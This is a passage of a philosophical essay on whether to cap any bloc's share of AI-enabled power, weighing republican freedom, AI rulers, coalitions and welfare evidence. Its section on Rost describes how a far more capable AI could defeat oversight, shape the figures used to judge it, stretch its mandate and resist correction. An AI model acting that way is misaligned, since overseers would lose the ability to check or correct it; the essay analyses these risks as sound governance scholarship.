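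From this he infers that people should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as possible while something can still interfere with them when that is right. He finds a precedent in the work of the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing parental power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

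Luck's two futures don't establish as much as he needs. In the story, humans hold unchecked power over the aliens, so republicans have their own reason to want someone to stop the humans. They would add a third future, in which a body answerable to both humans and aliens prevents the attack without holding unchecked power over either. Luck leaves out this arrangement, which is the one republicans recommend, and compares only an AI that can never oppose people with one that nobody can oppose. The family is also a poor model for unchecked rule, because children grow up and, in most countries, a court can take them away from a cruel parent. Luck himself says that adults differ from children in ways that matter here.

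God is also good by definition, whereas people have to find out whether an AI or a Director is good. Luck recognizes this difference. He doubts that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom wouldn't make its existence bad. So he grants Sparrow's main point, that the ruled are less free, but denies that this settles whether such a ruler is bad. A defender of a cap who accepts Luck's reply has to weigh freedom against whatever good the ruler might do, which is part of the argument from welfare.

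### If freedom shrinks only with the chance of interference

Sparrow suspects that people overlook the problem because of the popular idea that you are free as long as nobody actually stops you. He adds that this idea suits the wealthy organisations that pay for research on friendly AI. But it also has serious defenders, including the political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who would reject premise 2. On their view, a person can be subject to great power without losing any freedom.

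They don't hold that a slave with an easy-going master is free. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020) explains that they count the slave as less free now because the master would interfere if the slave stopped being subservient. Carter's general claim is that people under domination are less free because, other things being equal, they are more likely to face constraints. On this view, a person loses a good deal of freedom if interference is in fact likely, and almost none if it is very unlikely.

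The gentle giant is a test of this view. Republicans can reply that the law would punish him if he attacked, but that reply doesn't apply to a ruler whom nobody can punish. Carter and Kramer don't need it, since on their view a reliably gentle giant takes away none of his neighbours' freedom, whether or not anyone could punish him.

Suppose a kind AI ruler would block one protest in 10,000, while the police in a clumsy democracy wrongly block one in 100. If freedom is judged by the chance of interference, people are freer to protest under the AI. Many people will dislike this conclusion, but Carter and Kramer accept results of this kind. According to Goldwater, they hold that democracy makes people freer than fascism only contingently.

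Their view still counts against more kind rulers than one might expect. Suppose the Director is generous to everyone who is polite about her. Someone in E can then criticise her or get medicine from A's factories, but not both. That is a lost option even if the person never wanted both. Most kindness among the powerful comes with such conditions, so the two views will often agree in practice. They disagree about a ruler whose kindness is unconditional and will stay that way.

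For that case Pettit relies on his second ground for concern, being under someone's power at all. He also thinks a slave is necessarily unfree, because a slave lacks the status of a free person and good luck can't provide it. Most opponents of the republican view accept that a slave who teaches himself to want only what his master allows hasn't thereby become free. Freedom doesn't depend on what the slave happens to want, so a republican can argue that it is odd to say he becomes free when his master happens to want the right things.

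Goldwater offers a position between the two. He argues that a prisoner who sits still is unfree because the walls interfere with his choices all the time, not because he would probably hit them if he moved. In the same way, a law interferes with what it forbids before the police arrive. A slave therefore always suffers actual interference, however mild the master, and Pettit's critics don't need to appeal to probabilities. On this view, people are unfree to start a war on aliens from the day the AI would stop them. But an AI that would never stop anyone from doing anything doesn't interfere at all, so the view doesn't support the republican complaint against a perfectly kind ruler. Harbour's *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* argues that neither Pettit's account nor Carter and Kramer's can explain the liberty that people lose under domination.

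Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, says that he and Kramer were disputing the meaning of freedom, not the republicans' political proposals. A defender of a cap could therefore accept their definition of freedom and still hold that it is wrong to leave people dependent on one actor's goodwill. But if she also agrees that only the chance of interference matters, she loses her complaint against a reliably kind ruler and needs a different ground for the cap.

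### Whether an AI can make anyone its inferior

Kolodny objects instead to subordination, which is ranking as the inferior of another natural person. As Pettit reads him, superior power alone isn't enough for subordination. The stronger party must also use the power or endorse it (for example, by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate), or the weaker party must submit to it with fear or gratitude.

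Because subordination depends on these attitudes, Pettit thinks people can end it without changing who has power over whom. His example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora's problem is solved if Torvald is entirely well-meaning and perhaps even regrets his power. On the republican view it isn't, because her liberties still depend on his will, and only a change in the law or customs would help her. Pettit sees another uncomfortable consequence, that a weaker party who could end the relation by being indifferent or defiant may be partly to blame for it if she is neither.

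Pettit may make it too easy for the stronger party to end subordination by a change of attitude. By the list he quotes, the weaker party's gratitude for "benign use (or nonuse)" of power is enough for subordination. Nora might still be grateful to Torvald after he had renounced everything, in which case his good attitude alone wouldn't have stopped her from being his inferior. Kolodny could use this to resist the verdict on *A Doll's House*. The Director's regret about her position would then not be enough either. The people of the other blocs would also have to stop fearing and thanking her, which would be hard while their hospitals run on her servers.

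The Director is still the clearest case for Kolodny. She is a person, her power over others is wide and lasting, and they can't escape it. Kolodny thinks an official's superior power need not subordinate anyone if impersonal reasons justify it and guide its use, the official's decisions apply to her as well, everyone has an equal opportunity to influence them, and she is accountable to the people she governs. Pettit notes that these conditions might be rules that a constitution forces on officials, or ideals that officials are morally required to follow. If ideals are enough, the Director can stop subordinating people by deciding to live up to them, even though nobody gains any power to hold her to that decision.

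Kolodny's view implies that an AI can't subordinate anyone, even if it is free and runs the world. He traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals, and thinks it is a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. His account covers only relations between individual, natural persons, which also excludes AIs. He accepts that being subject to "alien power" may be objectionable in its own right, but thinks inferiority is the more serious complaint.

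Kolodny does look behind institutions to the people in them. The state, he says, is "other people" once you take away the robes and badges. If a company's directors can tell a powerful AI what to do, they may subordinate the people it governs. Oddly, then, his ground would support a cap on a person with a loyal AI or on the people behind a company's AI, but not on an AI with nobody behind it. A Director who handed A over to a free AI would end the subordination but leave everyone as exposed as before.

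### What the ruler's bonds are made of

The ruler considered so far has only been kind. Many people would find it much easier to accept bound dominance, which is superior power whose holder is limited by a promise, a design or a constitution. For a republican, the value of such a limit depends mainly on who can remove it.

A promise is the weakest way to bind the Director. If she promises never to cut off E's hospitals, she can still break the promise whenever she likes. The risk to her reputation stops her only if she needs the good opinion of someone her AI can't replace.

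Built-in motives look like a stronger safeguard, at least in an AI. Sparrow thinks only an AI that can't want to harm people would leave them free. Under an AI that merely never will want to, they remain subject to its whims, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He has three doubts about the kind that can't want to. Something with hardwired limits on its desires may not be a real agent, and so not really intelligent. People probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence. If they did, what people want might drift away from its fixed idea of their interests.

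Luck answers the doubt about agency by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. Similarly, Swinburne's God can't hold any immoral or irrational desire, and few theologians conclude that he isn't an agent. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the other two doubts.

An AI that couldn't want to harm anyone is the hardest case for the republican, and Sparrow says that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits. The usual test for domination is whether the agent could interfere if its will turned against you. When its will can't turn, the test concerns a situation that can't arise, and the AI's strength is little like a master's power. A republican who still calls this domination is close to worrying about mere possibilities, as Kolodny accuses republicans of doing. She would do better to concede the case. Conceding does little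 damage to her position, because the case requires that nobody could change the AI's motives, including the AI and the people who built it. Nobody knows how to show that an AI is like this. Here her argument does rest on what people don't know, and she should say so.

The Director is human, so engineers cannot design her this way. They could build her AI to refuse unlawful orders, but if she can have it retrained, she can remove that refusal.

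A constitutional AI raises the same issue. According to Forethought, someone has to decide what constitution to align an AGI to, and the most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on unclear passages and amendments. The constitution then binds the AI but not the board. Things could be worse in a private company, where a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AGI worked. Many constitutional AIs would therefore be loyal AIs that answer to a committee instead of the Director. Who really rules depends on who can amend the constitution, interpret it and retrain the AI.

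Suppose instead that nobody can amend the constitution. No board controls the AI any more, but the AI has to interpret the text, and every vague clause leaves it a choice. The people it rules also have to live under whatever rules the drafters thought best.

That leaves the checks that the ruled hold themselves. An off-switch in E's hands, a veto, or a rival AI that E's citizens direct would each bind A without A's consent. These are the only checks on this list that don't depend on the goodwill of the ruler or of someone close to it.

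### Rost's test of a bounded superintelligence

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines how a check on power can exist on paper and be useless. It describes an AI ruler about as well-behaved as one could ask for, which Rost calls bounded superintelligent authority. This ruler meets five conditions. It is far more capable than any person or institution. A constitution confines it to a particular job, such as verifying treaties, and lower levels of government keep all their other powers. Human institutions may constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job.

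Rost then applies six tests, taken from AI safety research and the standards people use for unelected bodies. They are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether the AI accepts correction and shutdown), non-domination, subsidiarity (whether decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them) and resilience. Failing any one is enough to reject a proposal, and the bounded AI fails four for reasons built into the arrangement. Rost thinks that better institutions might fix the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need new theory.

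Non-domination fails because the AI is vastly more capable than anyone overseeing it. When an ordinary institution dominates people, republicans restructure its oversight or replace its officials, but a gap in ability leaves nothing of that kind to reform. People have a legal right to override the AI but may not be able to do so in practice, and Rost says the right alone is insufficient.

His comparison with central banks explains how overseers lose the practical ability to check those in power. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governors and eventually replace them. These checks are independent, so if the governors are secretive, legislators can still track inflation and replace them. If an AI is far more capable than its overseers, the checks all fail together, because each depends on the overseers being able to judge its performance for themselves.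 The AI might even shape the figures they use to judge it.

The AI's good behaviour makes matters worse, because it gives people less reason than a bad ruler would to keep their own institutions in working order, and lets them forget how to use them. Rost describes three ways in which the AI's limited mandate could grow. Legislatures might hand over more work because the AI does it well, a crisis might push it beyond its powers and people might approve afterwards, or its work might spread across the often vague boundaries between policy areas.

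Rost considers three ways such an AI could be made to accept correction: it genuinely values accepting limits, its architecture makes escape impossible, or it isn't capable of escaping. Making it value limits is itself the alignment problem, nobody has demonstrated such an architecture, and an AI that couldn't escape wouldn't be the superintelligence he set out to discuss. He allows that an AI might decide to accept correction because it needs people's trust, but a republican would see this as just another promise, since it depends on the AI's own decision.

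An obvious objection is that Rost built the result into the tests by taking them from democratic and republican theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests don't condemn everything. That is fair, though it won't persuade anyone who rejects the democratic standards. A better objection is that people often control what they don't understand. A patient can't follow her surgeon's reasoning, but she can refuse the operation. Someone can use an off-switch without knowing how the machine works, though understanding matters for knowing when to press it. Perhaps people need an adviser that understands the ruler and acts on the people's behalf. Rost suggests something similar when he says that a viable proposal would probably need several AIs that check one another.

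### When the bond has an expiry date

A time limit is a distinct constraint because it requires the ruler to give up power without anyone having to prove misconduct. In the Roman republic, the Senate could appoint a dictator for six months in an emergency. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis as dictator in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes this success to conditions that an AI ruler would remove: the dictator wasn't much more capable than his fellow citizens, he lived among people who expected him to step down, and he would have faced consequences for refusing.

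Forethought's preferred coalition project, which members would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years, depends on similar conditions. Forethought expects that if AI progress is fast enough, the leading project will at some point decide what happens next for the world. It might hand power back, "but that would be the project's choice". Outsiders would then have to trust the project to keep to the agreed date. Member governments are better placed because several of them have some control over the project, and the others can oppose any member that turns authoritarian.

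The coalition has a drawback that its time limit doesn't remove. Forethought points out that outside countries might keep a single government in check by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need. A coalition would have more military power and might contain the whole chip supply chain, so the same threats would be less effective. Widening a coalition therefore strengthens the checks its members place on each other but weakens the checks from outside. In the example, a coalition of A, B and C would hold 75 percent before any country grew, and D and E would have only its promise that the arrangement was temporary. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and says that other considerations might outweigh them, but a republican in E should notice that the strongest checks would belong to the coalition's members.

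### Limits on a ruler and control by the ruled

Luck quotes a definition by Samuel Arnold and John Harris on which B's power over A is arbitrary unless rules reliably constrain it and "give A control over B's exercise of that power". On this definition, a ruler's power can be arbitrary even when rules reliably constrain it, because those rules may give the ruler's subjects no control over its use.

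If A's constitutional AI ran on chips that made it physically unable to shut down E's electricity, the people of E would be safe from that, and to that extent the AI would have no power to dominate them. But they wouldn't have chosen the limit and couldn't change it. If a faulty power station in E threatened to explode, the AI couldn't cut it off even if they wanted it to. More importantly, the AI could still do whatever the limit didn't cover, such as slowing E's payments system or turning away its students. A list of prohibitions protects only the liberties its drafters thought of, while control over the AI also protects people in situations nobody foresaw. This matters a good deal because AI keeps changing what can be interfered with.

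The people being ruled must also hold the control themselves. Residents of E have no control over A's government when A's own voters restrain it, and they would have none if a god, a founder or excellent engineering restrained it. A republican will accept constrained dominance when the constraints give the people under it real power to stop the ruler, though it is then hardly dominance.

The table shows what each view implies for people outside A if the ruler is reliably kind. The verdicts on the constitutional AI extend these philosophers' views, since none of them discusses exactly that case.

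| Ruler | Non-domination (Pettit, Sparrow) | Optimal freedom (Luck) | Chance of interference (Carter and Kramer) | Non-subordination (Kolodny, on Pettit's reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI that answers to nobody | Wronged: they keep their liberties only while it lets them | Less free, but not wronged if it interferes only when that is right | Not made unfree, if interference really is very unlikely | Not subordinated, because the AI is not a natural person; being under its power may still be objectionable |
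| Person served by a loyal AI | Wronged: everything depends on her will | Not wronged only if she too would interfere solely for the right reasons | Less free to the extent that she, or whoever inherits the AI, may change | Wronged if she uses or welcomes her power, unless the tempering conditions hold |
| AI obeying a constitution that its owners can amend | Wronged by the owners, who hold the real power | As for the person with a loyal AI, applied to the owners | Less free to the extent that the owners may change the rules | Wronged by the owners on the same terms as by the person |
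| AI obeying a constitution that nobody can amend | Not dominated where the limits truly remove its power; wronged wherever it has discretion | Not wronged if the rules leave it free to do what is right and nothing worse | Unfree to do what the rules forbid, and otherwise hardly affected | Not subordinated, because nobody stands behind the AI |
| Any of these, if the ruled can stop it in practice | Not wronged, if the check protects each of them | Not wronged, though the check might prevent some justified interference | Depends on how often interference still happens | Not wronged, if they share the check equally and the people in charge answer to them |

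## Answering the objection that a cap only moves domination elsewhere

Somebody has to be able to enforce a cap. Suppose there are five blocs, and bloc A may hold at most 30 percent of AI-enabled power. The other four then hold at least 70 percent, and the case for the cap assumes that together they could stop A from taking more. But a coalition that strong could also overrun A, whose people have the same claim to non-domination as anyone else, so the cap might only replace one dominator with another.

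Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, makes a similar objection to republicanism in general. He argues that people are free from domination by their government only if they could resist it together, and that a people with that power could also use it against any one of its members. He concludes that either the state or the rest of the people dominates each citizen.

### Three masters and a slave

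Simpson's argument depends on whether people can dominate someone they could harm only by acting together. He imagines three masters, any two of whom can interfere with a slave, though none can do so alone. In one version, one master is eager to interfere, but the other two are kind and won't join in. The slave does as he likes only because the kind masters let him, since either could change her mind and join the eager one.

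In another version all three masters are kind, and Simpson thinks they still jointly dominate the slave. It still makes sense for him to ingratiate himself with them. The only difference is that the eager master now means well too, and republicans hold that a master's good intentions can't make anyone free.

Simpson's realistic parallel is a young Dalit, a member of the lowest group in India's caste order, who takes water from a village well that upper castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker, but if an angry Brahmin looks for help attacking him, his safety depends on what the bystanders decide. Now suppose all the villagers have come to reject caste, and he pumps water without thinking of danger. They could still attack him, because only their convictions have changed. Simpson argues that by Pettit's standards the young man is no freer than before.

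A republican might reply that only an agent can dominate, and that three masters who haven't combined are not an agent. Simpson thinks this reply would undermine Pettit's own theory. Pettit relies on the people's power to resist a government that ignores them, and they must have that power before they organise, even though nobody can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer. They are able to save him before anyone has linked arms, though none of them could do it alone. If the masters don't have this sort of power over the slave, the people don't have it over the state, and nothing stops the state from dominating everyone.

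An equal say in the group's decisions doesn't protect people either, since a gang can still turn on a member who had as much influence as everyone else. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue, which he says the older republican tradition accepted and Pettit cannot. This would be a problem for defenders of a cap, because the cap was meant to make people's liberties independent of anyone's goodwill.

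Kolodny's version, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), is broader. As Icardi (2025) explains in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Kolodny adds to his complaint about mere possibilities the point that republicans think any kind of agent can dominate, including a group. You would surely suffer interference if every other person and organisation wanted to interfere with you, so he thinks republicans must say that some possible combination of others always dominates you. His argument needs only the fact that people can combine, not Simpson's claim about popular resistance.

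Others have raised similar objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Keith Dowding described the "coalition problem" in 2011. Carter (2019) argues in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that a closely related ideal fails because it counts even improbable constraints as a loss of freedom, which makes unfreedom ubiquitous. If domination is everywhere, it can't explain why a bloc with 60 percent is worse than one with 30, and a cap would have no republican purpose.

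### When a group can act and when it only might

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept most of Simpson's steps but deny that any collection of people who might combine already has the power it would have after combining. Their main example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the many people living near her route could attack her successfully, but no one could do it alone. Lovett and Pettit say that two neighbours who both want to attack her don't yet dominate her, because each must also know that the other wants to, and both must know of a way to do it, such as a time and place to meet. In a reasonably healthy society it is risky to sound out a neighbour about a mugging, so most such pairs never meet these conditions.

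A Black customer in the American South in the early twentieth century walks into a café full of white people, all of whom know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will support that person. They dominate him as soon as he enters, even if nobody says a word. In his 2026 paper, Pettit uses a similar café, full of hostile racists, to show that hostility alone isn't enough for domination. The racists dominate a newcomer only if each knows the others would support an attempt to taunt him or throw him out.

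Lovett and Pettit think the people of a good democracy are ready to act against an abusive government but not against a random neighbour. A protester can expect support because everyone knows the constitutional rules and many civic groups are watching for breaches. The same groups would probably condemn someone who tried to raise a mob against one citizen. Lovett and Pettit admit that people may have no such power over their government if it intimidates them or if most citizens don't care. Ingham and Lovett (2019) also hold that Simpson's dilemma is only apparent.

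In his 2026 restatement, Pettit distinguishes two kinds of group. A plan-making body can decide what to do in circumstances nobody foresaw. His example is a local council that looks for ways to reduce danger on the roads, in schools or at the beach. A plan-taking team has only ready-made responses to a limited list of situations. The lifeguards the council hires, for example, know what to do if a swimmer gets cramp or a current carries someone out to sea. Pettit counts the people of a democracy as a plan-taking team. They have arrangements for voting, protesting and challenging the constitution, but none for persecuting one citizen. Drivers similarly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road together, but those rules give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

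This is a useful reply to the worry about the checking coalition. If the other blocs agree only to stop supplying chips to any bloc that passes 30 percent, they are like lifeguards, and A's people have little to fear from them while A stays below the line. If they instead set up a council to decide how to deal with A, the council can plan against A with 70 percent of AI-enabled power behind it, even though no member has broken the cap. So a defender of a cap who relies on Pettit has to insist on a coalition with narrow, fixed tasks.

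Pettit adds that even lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Whoever measures A's share might have similar power, because a small change in how chips or models are counted could put A over the limit. This argument doesn't solve the practical problem of who should enforce a cap.

### Where the reply is weak

Groups can use arrangements made for one purpose to pursue another. Pettit concedes in a note that Americans went outside their existing constitutional rules to replace the constitution in 1787. He says that a people in this position might come to have the power to do this, but doesn't already have it. However, people who have learned to act together have leaders, meeting places and some trust in one another, and they need little more to form a new plan. Lorry drivers, for example, follow the rules of the road like everyone else, but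 have sometimes agreed to block roads.

Kolodny also argues that people who can check the state can stop checking it, and so let it attack someone on their behalf. Pettit replies that having a joint plan to check the state doesn't give people a joint plan to stop. This reply is also too quick, because stopping may not need a plan. A protest works only if many people turn up, but each of them can stay at home without consulting anyone. Pettit could fairly say that people who drift into apathy aren't exercising a common will, and so don't dominate the person they abandon, but that person has still lost her protection.

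Small groups pose the biggest difficulty. Lovett and Pettit grant that three masters might easily discover each other's wishes and agree on a method, which would give the slave good reason to fear them and defer to them. They still deny that the masters dominate him as a team. They think his fear is a response to the probability that the masters will acquire joint power, and that the eyeball test applies only where someone already has power. They compare the test to checking whether a child's spots have gone, which shows that she has recovered from measles only if she had measles.

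That is consistent, but awkward for a theory that began with slaves who flatter their masters. This slave has to flatter all three masters, yet the theory implies no joint domination because the masters haven't yet talked to each other. Lovett and Pettit's argument works well for millions of strangers, but a world of five blocs is much more like the case of the three masters.

Icardi suggests another response, based on the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's view that domination requires a lasting inequality built into social structures. On this view, an armed mugger who happens to find you alone has only opportunistic power, which disappears when somebody else turns up. Kolodny (2025) objects in his reply to critics, *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, that this is an account of social hierarchy, his own concern, and no longer of domination. Gädeke's view would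 also be a problem for a cap that let A and B keep large shares indefinitely, because those shares might count as a lasting inequality that the cap permits.

### A and B with 53 percent

Under the cap, A holds 30 percent, B 23, C and D 18 each, and E 11. Assume for simplicity that a group with more than half of all AI-enabled power can override the rest. A and B, with 53 percent together, are then the only pair that could do so. Before the cap, when A held 40 percent, it could have formed a majority with B, C or D. So the cap reduces the number of dangerous pairs from three to one. No cap could remove the danger from larger groups, because even if each of the five blocs held 20 percent, any three would hold 60.

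A majority of 53 to 47 may not be much of an advantage. On Andreas Schmidt's view domination doesn't require one, because gunslingers with equal power can dominate each other. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* replies that anyone who accepts this verdict must also accept conclusions that most theorists of domination would reject. If domination does require a clear advantage, C, D and E might be safe as long as they stood together. But if C and D stayed out of a dispute, E would face A and B with 11 percent against 53. People in E therefore depend on C and D as well as on A and B, and C can withdraw its help at will.

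Simpson's argument implies that A and B dominate the other blocs even before they make a pact, because they would succeed if they both decided to act. By Lovett and Pettit's conditions, they don't, unless each already knows that the other would join in and how they would do it. Their view seems right if A and B are rivals who distrust each other. It is much less reassuring if A and B are close allies with a joint military command, who may need only the wish to attack. In that case, Lovett and Pettit would agree with Simpson that A and B dominate the rest.

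A secret pact removes the disagreement between A and B by giving them a shared aim and method, even if people in E don't know about it. The terms matter, because a pact to defend each other's data centres against attack gives A and B only one narrow plan, while a joint command lets them plan against anyone. A joint command would make them a single actor with 53 percent, although an inspector who counted the blocs separately would find both below the ceiling. The cap would have to treat the parties to such a pact as one actor and require blocs to disclose their agreements, but they would not disclose a secret pact.

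AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, could make pacts much quicker and easier to form. Neither Simpson nor Lovett and Pettit discuss this case, so this is an inference from Lovett and Pettit's conditions. Their jogger is fairly safe because would-be attackers find it hard and dangerous to find each other and agree on a plan. Agents negotiating for A and B could find out at little risk whether the other side was interested, draft a joint plan in minutes and keep it up to date for every likely dispute. A and B would then lack only the shared wish to act, and on Lovett and Pettit's account, a group that lacks only the wish already dominates. Their reply would still be valid, but it would apply to far fewer people.

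Two things count against this inference. C, D and E could use agents too, and might form a defensive pact just as fast. A and B would also have to believe each other, and a quick promise isn't necessarily a reliable one. Even so, C, D and E together could raise only 47 percent. The cap still gives people in E some protection, because A can't override them without the help of either B or both C and D. A republican would want more protection than this, since people in E still depend partly on the goodwill of those blocs.

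### Whether the people who set a cap dominate those born later

Simpson doesn't think social norms could protect people without anyone intending it, because disapproval deters few thieves and still fewer murderers, but he remarks in passing that machines might one day do so. A cap built into chips that nobody could alter would protect people this way. No coalition would have to decide to enforce it, so no enforcer could dominate anyone. But nobody could correct it either, including people born after it was made.

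Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that no society can make a perpetual constitution. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every law should expire after that time. Enforcing a law for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right". By his reasoning, even a wise permanent cap would lose its authority within a generation.

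It's less clear that the people who set the cap would dominate their descendants. On Pettit's definition, a dominator must be able to interfere at will, which the dead can't do. If the cap can't be changed, the people who set it can't use it to threaten anyone even while they're alive. The philosopher John Nolt, writing about climate change, takes a wider view of domination. He argues that people alive now dominate posterity through their greenhouse gas emissions, partly because later people can't hold them to account. But every generation affects later ones in ways they can't resist, so this view risks counting every generation as dominating those that follow.

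The cap might not deprive later people of any basic liberty either, because a basic liberty has to be open to everyone and at most three actors could hold more than 30 percent at once. Without a cap, if some bloc became unbeatable, later generations would be born under an actual master.

A better complaint is that later people would have no control over an important law they live under. Pettit says that citizens can uphold a constitutional limit by letting it "stand without taking any available steps to lift it". If no steps are available, citizens live under the limit without upholding it. Some of the power would also lie with the living. If chips stopped being a good measure of power, the blocs that gained from the old measure could insist on it and claim that they were unable to change it. Later people would then have a complaint against living blocs that benefit from a rule nobody can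 reform.

A cap that is hard to amend avoids most of this, if the procedure is well chosen. Weighting votes by share would be a mistake, since A and B could raise their own cap with their combined 53 percent. Unanimity would let any one bloc keep an outdated rule in force. If four of the five blocs had to agree, A and B would need two of the others to raise the cap, and the other four would all have to agree to lower it against A's wishes. Those four could still weaken A unfairly, so A's people would need some guarantee against a cap aimed only at them.

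Jefferson argued that a power of repeal is not enough, because representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures and bribery corrupts them, so a bad law can survive although most people want it gone. He therefore preferred laws that lapse unless people renew them. Madison answered in 1790 that a government with a fixed end date might leave a gap with no government. Madison's worry is the more serious one for a cap, because an actor might need only a short lapse to become too powerful for the others to stop. Reviewing the cap on a fixed date, while keeping the old one in force until enough blocs agree on a new one, would partly address Jefferson's concern without creating a gap.

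On this reading, a permanent cap has no expiry date and can still be amended, since republicans have good reason to reject one that can never be amended. But the amendment procedure would be open to the same secret pacts as everything else. A and B might offer C and D cheap access to their models in exchange for the two votes they need, and E would have to live with the result.

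## Making the case from welfare

Someone who doesn't object to living under a kind ruler may still want a cap, because the ruler might turn out not to be kind. The welfare case for a cap is that people's lives go better with it in expectation. To judge this, someone has to list the possible outcomes, decide how good each would be, and weight each by its probability.

On this view a cap is a kind of insurance. People give up whatever a single leader might have achieved, such as faster growth or an end to rivalry between great powers, and in return they avoid the worst leaders. The trade can be worthwhile even if most possible leaders would do well, just as fire insurance can be worth buying although most houses never burn down. The worst leaders needn't be malicious. The Director might care deeply about the people of E and still ruin them with a farming policy she is sure will work.

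### Growth and famine under concentrated rule

The welfare case depends on what happens under autocrats on average. Many people believe in benevolent autocrats. According to *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank study of how much individual leaders contribute to growth, fast growth is part of the story used to justify the rule of Deng Xiaoping in China, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Paul Kagame in Rwanda. That story may be true of some of them.

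In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, using a measure of democracy that records 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Democracies also differ from other countries in history and culture, so simply comparing their growth would be misleading. Comparing each country before and after it became a democracy would be misleading too, because GDP tends to dip before the change and some of the later growth may only be recovery.

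Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They compared countries with themselves over time while controlling for recent GDP. They also estimated from recent GDP how likely each country was to democratise, and adjusted the comparison for that. Finally, they used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, so a country may democratise because its neighbours did and not because of its own economy. All three methods gave similar results. Twenty-five years after a country becomes a democracy, its GDP per person is about 20 to 25 percent higher than it would have been otherwise, which is less than one percentage point of extra growth a year.

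For a ruler with advanced AI, the reasons for this gain matter more than its size. Acemoglu and colleagues are less sure of the reasons, but their results suggest that democracies invest more, carry out more economic reforms, provide better schooling and health care, and have less unrest. MIT News reports that Acemoglu emphasises broad investment in health and skills, which authoritarian states lack. If AI systems did all the work, a ruler's economy could grow without that investment. So the study may overstate how much such a ruler would harm output and understate how much she would harm people.

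The study also compares governments within countries, which a cap on blocs wouldn't change. Five dictatorships could all comply with a 30 percent ceiling.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests whether individual leaders affect economic growth. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so the study looks only at those who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths has nothing to do with the economy. The data cover 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, the study excludes the 28 who were assassinated and has enough growth data for 57 of the others. Growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same country. A leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The effect appeared in autocracies but not in democracies,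 and it was strongest where the ruler faced no parties or legislature.

Over 25 years, an extra 1.5 points of growth a year would make a country about 45 percent richer, roughly twice the gain from democracy. This suggests that the right autocrat may do more for growth than elections do, but nobody has a reliable way of choosing the right one, and a bad autocrat does as much damage as a good one does good. In an earlier draft, *Do Leaders Matter?* (2003), Jones and Olken claimed that growth tends to improve substantially after an autocrat dies. In the 2005 abstract they claim only that it changes, so a defender of a cap shouldn't rely on the stronger claim.

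A wide spread of outcomes doesn't justify insurance by itself. If good autocrats helped people as much as bad ones hurt them, the average would be the same with or without autocrats. The usual reply is that losses matter more than equal gains, since halving a poor family's income hurts it more than a rise of the same amount would help. Some losses are also permanent, such as the harm to a country that can never remove a bad ruler.

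AI might reduce some of this spread. Jones and Olken found that leaders have large effects on monetary policy, and an excellent AI adviser might help a mediocre ruler make fewer mistakes there. But good advice doesn't change what rulers want, and a ruler with loyal AI would face even fewer constraints than the autocrats in the study. The study's method also relies on rulers dying, so it wouldn't work for an AI ruler that never died.

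Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India's last great famine was in 1943, four years before independence. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed nearly 30 million people by Sen's count. Sen's evidence is a historical pattern without the statistical controls of the growth studies, and critics have suggested exceptions, such as Malawi in 2002. Sen thinks that elections and newspapers give governments a reason to prevent famine, and that newspapers also reveal where people are starving. In China, officials exaggerated harvests, and the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

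AI could solve the information problem, since satellites and accurate models can count grain without relying on frightened officials, but it wouldn't give a ruler any reason to act on the count. Sen points out that preventing a famine has usually been cheap, because famines rarely affect more than a small part of the population. Governments still let them happen, and the rulers themselves didn't go hungry. So even if advanced AI made a ruler so rich that she could easily afford to feed everybody, she might still let a famine happen.

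### Can secure power make a ruler better?

In August 2026, two writers published a debate about what would happen if powerful AI obeyed one person or a handful of people. They revised their statements in response to each other for about a month and still disagreed at the end. Both would prefer that nobody built powerful AI, or that it followed human morality instead of someone's orders.

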